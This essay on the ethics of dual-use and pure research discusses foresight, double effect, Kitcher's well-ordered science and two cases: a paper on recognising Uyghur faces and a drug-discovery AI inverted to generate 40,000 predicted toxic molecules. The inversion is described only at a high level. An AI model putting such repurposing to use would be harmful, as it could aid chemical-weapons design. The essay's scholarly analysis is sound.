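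Isolationists can reply that almost any disaster looks foreseeable afterwards. This is a good reason to judge researchers by what a competent colleague could have expected at the time. By that test Einstein is not responsible for the bomb, since nobody in 1905 could have told him how to avoid contributing to it. Forge agrees that responsibility for outcomes hardly arises with highly theoretical research, whose applications come late or as a surprise, but he points out that very little research is like that. Most scientists solve puzzles within an established theory, and they often know what people in industry or government are doing with it. Forge's university scientist, who shows a company his results before he publishes them, has good reason to expect the company to use them.

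Bridgman himself observed in Physics Today that most technological advances follow rather closely on the discoveries that made them possible, which weakens the premise further. If so, a researcher often needs to look only a few years ahead, and she can know a good deal about who wants to use her result.

Researchers can bear responsibility without predicting a particular misuse if the worst outcome is bad enough. The philosopher David Koepsell argued this in a 2010 article, "On Genies and Bottles", about research whose misuse could threaten whole populations or species. He urged scientists to consider humanity as a whole, as medical researchers already consider the people who take part in their experiments. If a line of research has a one in ten thousand chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people, an attack is very unlikely, but the expected toll is still a hundred deaths.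 Few scientists would accept that toll from an experiment in their own laboratory. However, nobody knows such probabilities precisely, and a critic can attach a tiny chance of catastrophe to almost anything. Koepsell's approach works best when there is a specific reason for alarm, such as an experiment that has already produced something dangerous.

In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, an international network of scientific academies, issued a statement on biosecurity that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the panel asked scientists always to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their activities, and added that an individual's good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse.

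### Freedom of inquiry and the public's claim

Bridgman's premise about freedom conflates two views that Thomas Douglas separates. *Scientific libertarianism* holds that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists free to choose their aims and methods. *Scientific isolationism* holds that scientists may ignore the uses of their work when making those choices. A libertarian has a strong argument against government censorship of biology journals. But libertarianism doesn't help a biologist who is already free to publish decide whether she should, because she can have a right to publish something and still be wrong to do it.

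Some academics worry that accepting responsibility would lead to restrictions. Respondents in *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* argued that early and presumptuous concerns about safety might make researchers discard something beneficial. The worry is reasonable, particularly when an experiment is many steps from any product. It is a reason to be careful about when to restrict research, but scientists can do that only if they think about how the research might be used.

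Janet Kourany gives the public a more direct claim on scientists. According to the Prindle Institute's summary, she argues that scientists have moral responsibilities because science has caused harm, because people pay for it through taxes and purchases, and because it shapes the society they live in. The argument from funding is a useful reply to scientists who want public money but no public obligations. The argument from harm is also needed, because it applies even to a mathematician with a private income, who could otherwise publish anything she liked.

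Isolationists have one more defence, which Thomas Douglas considers the most promising. Perhaps society can divide its moral labour, so that scientists make discoveries while regulators, ethicists and politicians deal with the uses. *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* reports that some participants in workshops on biotechnology took this view, saying that researchers mainly want to answer fundamental questions and that people with other expertise might be better placed to assess long-term effects.

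A division of labour can excuse a scientist from doing the whole assessment of possible harm herself, just as a surgeon can rely on an electrician who has inspected the hospital's wiring. But a new result in pure research may have no regulator, because there is no product yet, and often nobody outside the specialty understands what the result makes possible. Heather Douglas therefore argues that the rest of society can't reasonably carry scientists' responsibilities for them. Thomas Douglas concludes that the division of moral labour supports at most a very weak isolationism, with little practical importance for dual-use research.

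### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

A scientist who has thought about misuse and goes ahead may still feel that she is morally different from a weapons designer. The *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, is the best-known attempt to explain the difference. It permits an action with a good and a bad effect under four conditions:

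- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example is a pilot who bombs an arms factory and foresees that some people living nearby will die. Many people think he may be justified if the factory is important enough, but that a pilot who kills the same number of residents to terrify the rest is not.

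A pure researcher who publishes a risky result usually satisfies the first three conditions easily. She wants people to understand the virus or the algorithm, and would be delighted if no one ever misused it. But her aim can't help her satisfy the fourth condition. A result that adds little to understanding and greatly helps criminals fails that condition. So under the doctrine, she still has to consider how the result is likely to be used.

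The difference between intending harm and foreseeing it matters most in three situations. It matters when people assign blame afterwards, since a researcher who wanted to arm a murderer is plainly worse than one who took a poor risk. It also matters when harm is part of the plan. Suppose a security researcher publishes a way of breaking into a company's software because he expects the resulting thefts to force the company to repair it. He intends the thefts as a means to safer software. Finally, it may matter when the benefits only slightly outweigh the harms, because people who accept the doctrine of double effect demand a stronger justification for intended harm than for foreseen harm.

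Some philosophers think intention matters only to blame. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions mainly affect what her action shows about her, and seldom whether the action is permissible. A journal editor deciding about a paper has practical reasons to agree with him. She can't see the authors' motives, and readers will have the same information whatever they were.

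### The excuse that someone else would have done it

Researchers also say that a rival would have done the work if they had refused. This is often true, since several groups may be working from the same papers with the same equipment, and the puzzle-solving research Forge describes is easier to replace than a new theory. If the harm would have happened anyway, the researcher seems to have added nothing to it.

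The argument that someone else would soon have made the same discovery is hard to combine with the claim that science is unpredictable. If a scientist couldn't foresee how anyone would use her result, she probably can't know that a competitor would have found it by the spring.

Even if a rival would have published the same result, the timing usually matters. Suppose the rival would have published a year later. Publishing first then brings both the harm and the benefit forward by a year, which could be important if people needed that year to prepare. A researcher who discounts the harm because it was inevitable has to discount the benefit for the same reason, and a result whose harms outweighed its benefits may still do so after both are discounted. Whether likely independent discovery is a reason to publish a finding that already exists is a separate question.

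The excuse also fails when many people can use it. If ten laboratories could each do the same dangerous work, each can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing. If that excused them, the harm would be nobody's fault, even though all ten had been willing to cause it. A more sensible view is that whoever did the work is responsible for it, and that all ten had a reason to agree not to do it.

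Bernard Williams described the hardest version in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously, so George could reduce the harm by accepting. Williams thought that a morality that simply told him to accept would ignore the importance of what George himself stands for and does. Even if George should take the job, his reason would be that he can slow the work down. That reason doesn't apply to a researcher who intends to do the work as quickly and as well as her rival.

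### Responsibility in proportion to foresight

If the argument for complete innocence fails, one can still hold the *graded view* that pure research often lowers a scientist's responsibility because she can foresee less. Someone with no use in mind, working far from any application, usually has less evidence about who might be harmed and fewer ways to prevent harm. A product designer has to think about users, so she has less excuse for overlooking the dangerous ones.

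| The researcher's state of mind | Example in research that aims at understanding | Responsibility for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Could not reasonably have foreseen it | Deriving a formula that others use in weapons work decades later | Little or none |
| Should have foreseen it but did not think | Publishing a study of how people fall for scams without asking how fraudsters would use it | Some, for negligence |
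| Foresaw it and took no reasonable care | Publishing the same study in a form that she knows fraudsters can copy | More, for recklessness |
| Wanted it to happen | Choosing a question because the answer would help a friend to defraud people | Most |

The researcher in the last row may also be curious, but her aim is no longer purely scientific. In the other rows the aim is the same but the responsibility differs, because responsibility depends on foresight. Whether research is pure or applied is only a rough sign of how much foresight to expect. An applied researcher may also be blameless if someone uses a harmless product in a way that nobody could have imagined.

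A researcher's responsibility can also grow while her aim stays the same. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had no weapon in mind when their experiments revealed nuclear fission in December 1938. A physicist who studied fission the following summer might have been just as curious, but by then his colleagues were openly discussing chain reactions. The same change can happen within one project. In a case Koepsell discusses, from around 2000, Australian scientists who were looking for a way to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus far more lethal. They could say the result surprised them, but they knew what they had found by the time they published it in 2001.

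Under the graded view, a scientist could lower her responsibility by staying uninformed about possible harms. The view therefore needs a duty to find out, which Heather Douglas's account of negligence provides. The duty should be stronger when the possible harm is severe and when finding out is easy, as when the scientist can ask a nearby colleague who works on fraud. Upworthy Science gives Douglas's example of researchers working on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The researchers looked beyond the invasive species they hoped to control and modelled what would happen if a drive reached populations they had not targeted, and some of them gave up certain plans for using it.

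The foresight must also be specific enough to act on. Almost any basic discovery will eventually help somebody do something bad, but a physicist who knows only that has no reason to choose one experiment over another. Under the graded view, researchers in cosmology therefore have a great deal of freedom, while those whose work has likely users who are already known have much less.

### The dispute over recognising minority faces

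*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, appeared online in August 2018 in a data-mining journal published by Wiley. According to Coda Story, a news site, four of the authors were professors in China and one in Australia, and Chinese government foundations helped fund the work. The researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China and looked for the facial features that best predicted ethnicity.

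The answer was a set of T-shaped regions of the face. IPVM, a research group that covers the surveillance industry, reports in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* that the best region, covering the eyes, nose and mouth, gave 78 percent accuracy. Guessing among the three groups would be right about a third of the time.

The authors suggested that the work might help anthropologists study how facial features evolve, which sounds like pure research. But they also wrote that face recognition had great potential in "border control, customs check, and public security", according to The Jakarta Post's *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (2021). China was already notorious for its mass detention of Uyghurs, and its police widely use cameras that alert them when someone who looks Uyghur walks past.

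The paper got little attention until a graduate student, Os Keyes, posted about it in May 2019. That September, four researchers asked Wiley to retract it because of how others were likely to use the technology. Wiley refused in November, saying the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology". It added that companies had designed face recognition mostly with white subjects and that research on other groups enriched the field.

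Wiley's first sentence is a short version of the innocence argument, and it fails for the reasons already given. The authors themselves had named public security, and in April 2019 the *New York Times* had described how Chinese police used face recognition to track Uyghurs, so Wiley did not need to predict an obscure misuse. It may have had less reason for suspicion when it published the paper, but it defended the paper after the warning.

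The second sentence is odder, because it praises the article for contributing to a better application, face recognition that works for everyone, just after Wiley had said that the article wasn't about applications. Even this benefit is doubtful. The method was good for telling ethnic groups apart, but the authors reported that their T-shaped regions were "not suitable for general face recognition", so it would not have helped a phone recognize a Uyghur student's face.

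The best defence of the paper would have been that it made little practical difference. Chinese firms were already selling ethnicity recognition to the police, and 78 percent accuracy on carefully posed and lit photographs of students gives little reason to expect good results from a camera in a crowded street. There is no public evidence that the paper led to anyone's detention. These facts reduce the harm that critics can fairly attribute to the paper, but the risk was still foreseeable. They also reduce the value of publishing it, since the benefit to anthropology was speculative.

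Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium who had pressed for retraction since 2019, told IPVM that it was "moral disengagement" to say that technology is neutral and that whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it. The *Nature* reporter Richard Van Noorden, whose account the Prindle Institute draws on, described a growing effort by like-minded scientists to persuade colleagues to denounce the studies behind unethical surveillance as well as its use, and to avoid working with firms and universities linked to it.

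The publisher and universities acted mostly on other grounds. In September 2020 Wiley issued an *Expression of Concern* (2020), a formal warning to readers, because the authors seemed to have misreported when they collected the photographs and had reused a figure without permission. In August 2021 Curtin University in Australia, where one author, Wanquan Liu, had worked, found that he had not obtained the students' informed consent or the required ethical approvals. It asked Wiley to retract the paper. Curtin also condemned the use of AI for ethnic profiling, as BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted* reported, but its findings against Liu concerned consent and approval.

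After reviewing the case again, Wiley added a note to *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022) in January 2022 saying that Curtin did not endorse the research, and removed the university's name from the article. The note also said that Dalian Minzu University had approved the study, though IPVM found that the approval letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper. In March 2024 Wiley published a *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), which gave further evidence about the age of the photographs. More than five years after publication, the correction was still a warning about the data, and it did not retract the paper or mention surveillance. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers did retract another study based on the same faces, because the database had been deleted and the authors did not answer questions about consent.

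The Prindle Institute argues that attention to consent undermines Wiley's defence, since people can give informed consent only if they know what a study is for. That is partly right. Researchers need permission to photograph students whatever they do with the pictures, so caring about consent doesn't commit anyone to judging later uses. But the consent form described the purpose only as non-commercial research, and didn't mention that the researchers would use the students' faces to identify ethnic groups. A student might well have agreed to a study of faces but refused to take part in one with that aim.

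Even a perfect consent form would have let the 300 students accept risks only for themselves. They could not consent for the people with most to lose, the millions of other Uyghurs whom a camera might one day identify. After the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a paper in December 2021 over doubts about consent, Moreau made a similar point, telling The Intercept (2021) that journals should also retract, and decline to publish, research "clearly linked to serious harm".

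## Ends-based and intrinsic accounts of the ethics of science

Moreau wanted journals to judge research on minority faces by the harm it could contribute to. Wiley's formal warning was about misreported dates and a reused figure, which would be faults in research on any subject. Philosophers of science differ in a similar way. Those who hold an *ends-based account* judge research by the ends that scientists intend it to serve or that people can expect it to serve. Those who hold an *intrinsic account* judge it by standards and goods internal to inquiry, such as truth, honesty and openness. These labels are only a way to sort positions in the literature. Most of the writers below don't use them, and several hold views that combine parts of both accounts.

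### Whose ends count

An ends-based judgement can concern what the researcher wants or what her work will probably do. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who hope to find the structure of an important molecule. One method will very likely work if enough of them pursue it. Another is risky but might give the answer quickly. The community does best if some chemists try each method, yet few people take up an unpromising line of work out of devotion to knowledge. A chemist who wants the prize for herself may still switch to the risky method because she has fewer rivals there, and her work then serves knowledge even though her own end is glory.

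Her own ends suggest she is a little vain, but she has made an excellent choice given the ends her work can be expected to serve. The opposite can also happen, as when a kind researcher develops a test to help hospitals find patients at risk, although the most likely buyers are insurers, who will use it to refuse cover. A researcher's own ends affect how much we blame her, but a funder choosing between two proposals needs to know what the work will probably do, which is the subject of Kitcher's theory.

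### Kitcher's case for moral assessment

Some truths, such as the gravitational pull of someone's toe on Jupiter, aren't worth knowing. Kitcher therefore takes science to aim at *significant* truth, and he argues that no measure of significance holds in every context. Magnus (2008) points out in *Regarding scientific significance* that a truth can lead to many others without being significant, since it may only help people catalogue trivia.

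Many questions matter because answering them would help answer other questions. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might offer a clue to the cause. Once they found the bacterium, the question stopped mattering, although the data were still accurate. Kitcher draws these dependencies as "significance graphs", in which arrows run from one question to another.

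In Kitcher's account, the significance of research ultimately comes from practical needs such as health or from what he calls natural curiosity. People want to know what the past was like or how living things grow, and a child who looks up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* has no use in mind. So Kitcher leaves room for pure research. A reviewer in *American Scientist* summarised his view as being that we must judge science for its own sake by its benefits, which is accurate only if satisfied curiosity counts as a benefit. He thinks that significance depends on people's interests but truth does not.

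If the significance of a truth depends on what people care about, scientists can't easily claim that the search for significant truths is separate from people's other concerns. Kitcher calls the assumption that it is separate "the myth of purity". A community could collect significant truths very efficiently and still carry out morally suspect projects. He therefore asks how a community should organise inquiry to promote all its values, of which knowledge is normally only one.

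He rejects majority voting, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because voters who know little about research would neglect valuable projects and put the money into a few hot topics. He imagines instead an ideal discussion among people who represent every viewpoint in society:

1. The representatives learn what different lines of research might offer, in understanding as well as in practical use, and revise their wishes accordingly.
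2. They explain their wishes to one another, take one another's needs seriously and draw up a shared list of outcomes, with a weight for each.
3. Experts with no personal stake estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.
4. An arbitrator excludes any way of doing the research that the representatives think would violate someone's rights, and works out the best use of each possible budget.
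5. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, by vote if they can't agree.

In the simplest case, the best use of a budget is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose two projects cost the same. One has a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 points, and the other has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 10. The first has the higher expected utility, at 10 points compared with 6. But it is unacceptable, whatever its score, if it can succeed only through experiments on unwilling patients.

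Once the results are in, the representatives go through a similar process to decide how to apply them. Kitcher calls science *well-ordered* if its institutions, however they work, reach the decisions that the representatives would have reached. He doesn't suggest actually holding such a meeting, since real people would do it badly and at great expense.

In *The Proper Ends of Science*, the philosopher Jeremy Simon (2006) objects that Kitcher must ultimately explain what science is in moral terms. On Simon's reading of Kitcher, science aims at significant truth, and an ideal discussion among people who respect one another settles what is significant, so whether an inquiry counts as science depends on what they would agree to. It would be odd, Simon says, for a laboratory to halt an experiment because a social revolution had made its question unscientific. He would count a question as fit for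 science if it interests anyone at all, and he treats whether people ought to pursue it as a separate moral question.

Magnus replies that the representatives only choose which outcomes matter, while experts work out which projects bear on them. He also says that people who say "that isn't science" may mean that the work is pseudoscience, bad science, or trivial. Kitcher's account is about triviality. On that account, a researcher who keeps recording the seasons of syphilis after the discovery of the bacterium is doing trivial work, but it is still science and may be done well.

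The dispute matters less for ethics than for the definition of science. Simon, and Kitcher as Magnus reads him, can both say that designing a new nerve agent is real science and that nobody should do it. Neither thinks that research is exempt from moral criticism because it aims at knowledge.

### Ideals for scientists and for their community

Kitcher's theory is about whole societies, which a chemist can't consult when choosing her next project. Kovac (2007), himself a chemist, offers her more direct advice in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*. He distinguishes moral rules, which set a minimum, from moral ideals, which are good to pursue but not wrong to fall short of. Faking data breaks a moral rule. Research into better methods of torture breaks the rule against harming people, even if it leads to new discoveries.

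Kovac thinks two ideals are enough for pure research. One is the "habit of truth", which means acting in ways that make discovery possible, and the other is the "gift economy", in which scientists earn their place in the community by contributing results to it. Applied and use-inspired research needs a further ideal because some practical ends are more worthwhile than others.

Kovac takes the further ideal from the philosopher Norman Care, who argued that all people, including future generations, share one fate. Care thought that because so many people are destitute and have so little effective help, capable people must put service to others ahead of self-realisation in major decisions such as choosing a career. Kovac applies this to choosing research problems. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that science generally works for evil when it provides "toys for the rich" and for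 good when it provides "necessities for the poor".

Care considered the sacrifice a duty, but Kovac considers it an ideal. A scientist who thinks only of service may lose the funding she needs to do anything useful, and she may not have the training for the most urgent problems. Technologies developed as toys for the rich also sometimes help the poor, as computers have.

This advice is good for someone choosing between research on malaria and research on face cream. It is less helpful for dual-use research, because Kovac explicitly sets aside the misuse of legitimate work. He also leaves pure scientists free to follow their interests, so whether the advice applies to a project depends largely on whether the project counts as pure, which is often unclear.

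In her 2018 talk *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, Heather Douglas argues that neither truth nor significant truth is an adequate aim for science, given the concerns about dual-use research and commercialisation. She distinguishes between the minimum we should accept from scientists and the ideals they might aim for, and argues that both demand more of the scientific community than of its members. For example, we might not criticise one virologist for ignoring a disease of poor countries, but if every virologist ignored it, the community would have failed. Douglas calls this misalignment between individual and communal standards productive. One advantage is that individual scientists can keep some freedom to follow their curiosity, provided the community makes up for what they neglect.

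### The goods and rules of inquiry

Merton described his norms as a sociologist, but they can also be read as ethics. On that reading, a scientist who hides her data, or dismisses an objection because of who made it, does something wrong, not just unusual. Scientists' own opinions can't establish that these acts are wrong. In *The Scientist’s Code of Ethics*, a post-World War II essay reprinted in *Physics Today*, Leys (2004) points out that restricting inquiry isn't wrong just because most chemists think so. Most chemists in 1850 thought that nobody could turn one element into another, and they were mistaken.

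A better argument starts from the purpose of the norms. No scientist can repeat all the earlier work she relies on, so she has to trust that strangers did it carefully and reported it honestly. Kovac concludes that science would collapse without the habit of truth and the gift economy. That is a strong reason for honesty and sharing if science is worth having. Many people would say it is worth having for its vaccines and bridges, which is an ends-based answer. A defender of an intrinsic account needs to say that understanding would be worth having even without them.

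Bridgman gave an intrinsic account of the value of science. He described understanding nature as a challenge to the utmost human capacity, and thought that people who met the challenge could accept no handicaps, so he found limits on tools or subject matter unthinkable. He didn't mention any product of research in his argument. For him, understanding was an achievement in which people use their highest powers, and its value didn't depend on what anyone did with it later.

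Bacon had said something similar three centuries earlier. Although he promised cures and new materials, he also called the contemplation of truth "worthier and loftier than all utility". Elsewhere he told readers to seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life", and Kourany observes that he never resolved the conflict. In 1883 the editors of the journal *Science* granted that discovering truth for its own sake was nobler than merely applying other people's discoveries, but they ranked investigators who did both, as Alexander Graham Bell had done with the telephone, above those who did only one.

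The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout have more recently claimed that truths about the structure of the world are valuable in themselves, and that physicists therefore had good reason to look for the Higgs boson even if nothing practical came of it. Magnus complains that they give no argument for this, and it is hard to see what argument they could give. They might ask us to compare two equally comfortable worlds, one where people understand how species arose and one where nobody does. Most of us would prefer the first. But Kitcher can reply that we prefer it because we are curious, as his theory predicts.

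### Why truth need not come first

Even if truth is valuable in itself, it may not be more important than everything else. Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, questions the assumption that it is. One of his cases is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks. In one trial, eight patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths, compared with one patient taking another drug. The article reporting the trial mentioned only five heart attacks among the patients on Vioxx. According to its lead author, Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial.

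Hicks thinks the obvious criticism, that the company wrongly put profit before truth, would persuade academics, who already agree, but not an executive who values the truth about a drug only as a means of making money. Such an executive would have a reason to sacrifice the truth whenever it threatened sales.

Hicks instead starts from the aims of particular activities. Every activity has *constitutive values*, which are the goods it exists to pursue, and *contextual values*, which come from outside. The two can support or obstruct each other. Archaeologists had based much of their account of human origins on stone weapons, which they took to be men's tools. From the 1980s, feminist archaeologists drew attention to the plainer tools in villages and on house floors, and argued that the wider evidence counted against the theory that men's hunting had driven human evolution. A political value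 from outside archaeology thus helped in the search for truth, whereas a commercial value obstructed it in the Vioxx case.

Hicks then criticises the company by the drug industry's own values. He argues that profit is worth having only for what people can do with it, whereas health is worth having for itself. He concludes that health is a constitutive value of the industry, and that profit is merely the market's incentive to provide it. By those values, the company was wrong to sacrifice patients' health for sales, and honest reporting would have served those values better. If an executive denied that the industry exists for the sake of health, Hicks would have to argue about what the industry is for, but that is probably easier than proving that truth outranks every other value.

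His discussion helps to separate two claims that defenders of pure science often make together: that knowledge has intrinsic value, and that only the internal standards of inquiry bind a scientist. A symphony may have intrinsic value, but its composer still shouldn't steal a piano to write it. Someone can believe that understanding the universe is good in itself and still think that a particular experiment would be too expensive or cause too many deaths. An ends-based account can also include knowledge for its own sake among the ends of research and weigh it against the others.

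People can also hold that only internal standards bind scientists without believing that knowledge has intrinsic value. They might give an ends-based argument for following an intrinsic code, appealing to the division of moral labour and claiming that society benefits more from science if scientists leave its uses to others.

### Forecasts and political control

People who judge research by its expected ends have to predict what it will lead to, and such predictions are often poor. Simon argued that well-ordered science would leave out work that hardly anyone cares about yet. Magnus thinks Gregor Mendel illustrates this objection better than Simon's own examples, such as Galileo. Mendel's research on peas went unrecognised until years after his death. No meeting of ideal representatives in the nineteenth century would have chosen to support it, yet it proved important to the study of heredity.

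Magnus considers three replies on Kitcher's behalf. The ideal representatives might use a perfect map of which questions bear on which, but then they would already know much of what they were paying scientists to find out. They might set aside some money for long shots, which is sensible but doesn't settle which long shots to fund. Or they might support pure research on the questions that people are naturally curious about, but curiosity depends on accidents such as the time of day. So the ideal meeting has no definite outcome to serve as a standard for real institutions.

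He concludes that we can't use well-ordered science to decide how much to spend on space exploration and how much on particle physics. But it can help us recognise bad arrangements, as when studies of mild complaints displace studies of severe ones, or when people are likely to apply a result in harmful ways. This is a considerable retreat from Kitcher's calculation of expected utilities. For dual-use research, recognising bad arrangements is often enough, because we can see that a particular project would be very useful to poisoners without ranking the whole of science.

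Political control is a more serious worry. If research is judged by its ends, governments will want to choose those ends, and some have chosen terrible ones. Leys mentions the German professors who joined the Nazis' investigations of race. The Soviet state backed Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theories of heredity, and biologists who disagreed lost their posts. Democracies usually direct research less forcefully, but Kovac notes that American funding agencies give higher priority to diseases that affect Americans than to malaria.

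Kitcher protects his ideal by making the representatives well informed, respectful of one another and attentive to people's rights. These conditions don't protect a real country from a minister who claims to know what ideal representatives would want. Kitcher also admits that a society might support only research that fits its values, and so never discover that those values were prejudiced. He would call its science well-ordered in a weak sense, because it did as well as its limited understanding allowed. Some citizens are also difficult to include in the imaginary meeting. Magnus, for example, leaves out a religious zealot who would believe nothing in the experts' reports. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that we have no reason to adopt the ideal.

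A defender of ends-based accounts can answer part of the worry by distinguishing the choice of questions from the choice of answers. Soviet officials did their worst damage to biology by deciding which theory of heredity was true. Kitcher's representatives decide only what to study and how to apply the results. A government that respected this limit could still neglect important subjects, but so could one that left scientists alone, because laboratories need money and their funders have priorities too. If people refuse to discuss the ends of research, existing funders will mostly choose them.

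### Honest work on a terrible weapon

Intrinsic accounts have trouble with good science done for a bad cause. A laboratory's staff might be designing a weapon that could kill everyone in a city, yet never fake a measurement. They might also welcome talented colleagues from every background, give credit fairly and abandon their favourite ideas when the evidence goes against them. If only the internal standards of inquiry count, they seem to be model scientists.

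Merton's norm of sharing provides one criticism of the laboratory, but it is the wrong one. The laboratory presumably keeps its results secret, and the staff could meet the criticism by publishing the design.

One reply is that internal standards determine whether someone is a good scientist, while ordinary morality determines whether she should be doing the work at all. Leys compares her to a mechanic who notices sawn-off shotguns in a car he is repairing. Mechanics aren't normally expected to judge where their customers are going, but this one will wonder whether he ought to call the police. Leys adds that he shouldn't expect the gangsters to pay for the repairs if he does call, or imagine that he is preventing crime if he ignores the guns. The reply seems right, and a defender of an intrinsic account can accept it and still believe that knowledge is good in itself, but must give up the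 claim that only internal standards bind a scientist.

Another reply is to include humane aims among the standards of science. Leys's version of the scientist's code includes duties to seek the truth, to publish it, and to do what one can to see that knowledge is used for the good of mankind. The weapons designers violate the third duty. Hicks likewise counts both truth and socially useful technology among the constitutive values of science. However, a standard about how people use results is a standard about ends, so anyone who adopts it has to make the same uncertain forecasts as Kitcher's experts.

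### Accounts that combine the two

Some philosophers combine the two kinds of account. *The source and status of values for socially responsible science* (Brown, 2012) examines Kourany's proposal that research should meet both epistemic standards, which concern evidence and reasoning, and ethical standards of social responsibility. Meeting one set of standards doesn't make up for failing the other. Careful but racist science is therefore unacceptable, as is well-meaning science with weak evidence. The honest weapons laboratory would meet the epistemic standards but fail the ethical ones.

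In Heather Douglas's view, as Brown explains it, values may directly guide what scientists study, which methods they allow and how they apply the results. When scientists decide whether a claim is true, values may affect only how much evidence they require. Suppose a toxicologist is testing a pesticide. If she wrongly calls it safe, people may fall ill, and if she wrongly calls it toxic, farmers lose a useful product. If the illness would be worse than the farmers' loss, she should accept weaker evidence of toxicity. But she may not call the pesticide toxic simply because she dislikes the manufacturer.

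Brown prefers Kourany's view because he sees no reason why evidence should always take priority over values. Evidence can be misleading, he argues, and value judgements can rest on good reasons. Astronomers long failed to detect the small apparent shifts in stars' positions that the earth's motion should produce, yet Copernicus's supporters were right not to give up his theory. The example shows that a good theory can survive an awkward observation, but not that a moral value could have settled whether the earth moves.

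Kourany's two standards are easier to defend if the ethical one governs which studies scientists carry out and what they do with the results, and the epistemic one governs what they conclude, because a dangerous finding can still be true. Hicks warns that these stages are hard to separate in practice. When feminist archaeologists chose to look for evidence against the accepted theories, they were already rejecting those theories. But the separation is usually clear enough in dual-use research, where people may agree that a result is correct but disagree about what to do with it.

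Combined views also have to specify whose values count. Kourany points to widespread agreement, including statements by the United Nations and the World Health Organization, and proposes that philosophers help scientific societies write detailed codes of ethics, with input from scientists and the people affected. Brown replies that reasonable people disagree even about fundamental values. And a general code can't settle every choice in a particular experiment, so scientists will still have to make some value judgements themselves.

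Combined views also don't always settle which duty an individual scientist should put first. Douglas (2014), in *Scientific Integrity in a Politicized World*, bases scientists' responsibilities on scientific integrity, the proper functioning of the scientific community and the legitimate demands of society, and holds that the last two matter no less than integrity. A researcher with one free afternoon may have to choose between checking her data, helping a student and finding out who might misuse her results. *The collective responsibilities of science* suggests that research groups can reconcile such duties by dividing them among their members. For example, one colleague might check the statistics while another talks to the people the work could harm. But if the statistics are sound and the danger is real, the group still has to decide together whether to publish.

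## How the two accounts classify mixed work

People who disagree about mixed work are often using different tests. On an ends-based account, the test can be either the researcher's own end or the foreseeable one, while on an intrinsic account it is the standards internal to inquiry. Both tests about ends also help sort research into pure and applied, because they concern its uses. The internal standards don't help with this because they apply equally to both kinds of research, so faking a measurement is as bad in cosmology as in research on paint.

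The tests classify three AI projects differently: a drug-discovery program that its owners used to design poisons, mathematical proofs from unreleased models, and a trial of chatbots as laboratory helpers.

### A drug-discovery program turned towards poisons

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference every two years on technologies that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to explain how someone could misuse its kind of software, a question the company's scientists had never considered.

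Their program normally generates molecules that might treat a disease, and gives them a lower score if they look toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, changed the program so that it scored toxicity as a benefit. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. Urbina and Ekins described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi.

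Ekins and his colleagues left the details of their approach out of the article, although the journal's reviewers could see them. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds that the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission. The editor and reviewers then removed further details.

This was applied work if judged by the researchers' own purpose, which was to warn people. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they hoped to give their field "a wake-up call". They learned something fairly general about this kind of software, but they looked for it because they had a talk to give on misuse. The slides mention that companies and government bodies later approached Ekins about collaborations and business ideas. This was good for his company, but there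 is no sign that he planned it.

The foreseeable end is harder to judge. Officials could use the warning, and the authors briefed the White House's science office, but a poisoner could also learn from the article that the idea works. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but didn't show that the proposed molecules are as toxic as predicted.

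Some specialists doubt that the danger is great. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that things that seem possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such software could still speed up making a weapon. If the sceptics are right, the article did little harm, but it was also less valuable as a warning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts this consequence, since she thinks regulating the software on this evidence could be premature.

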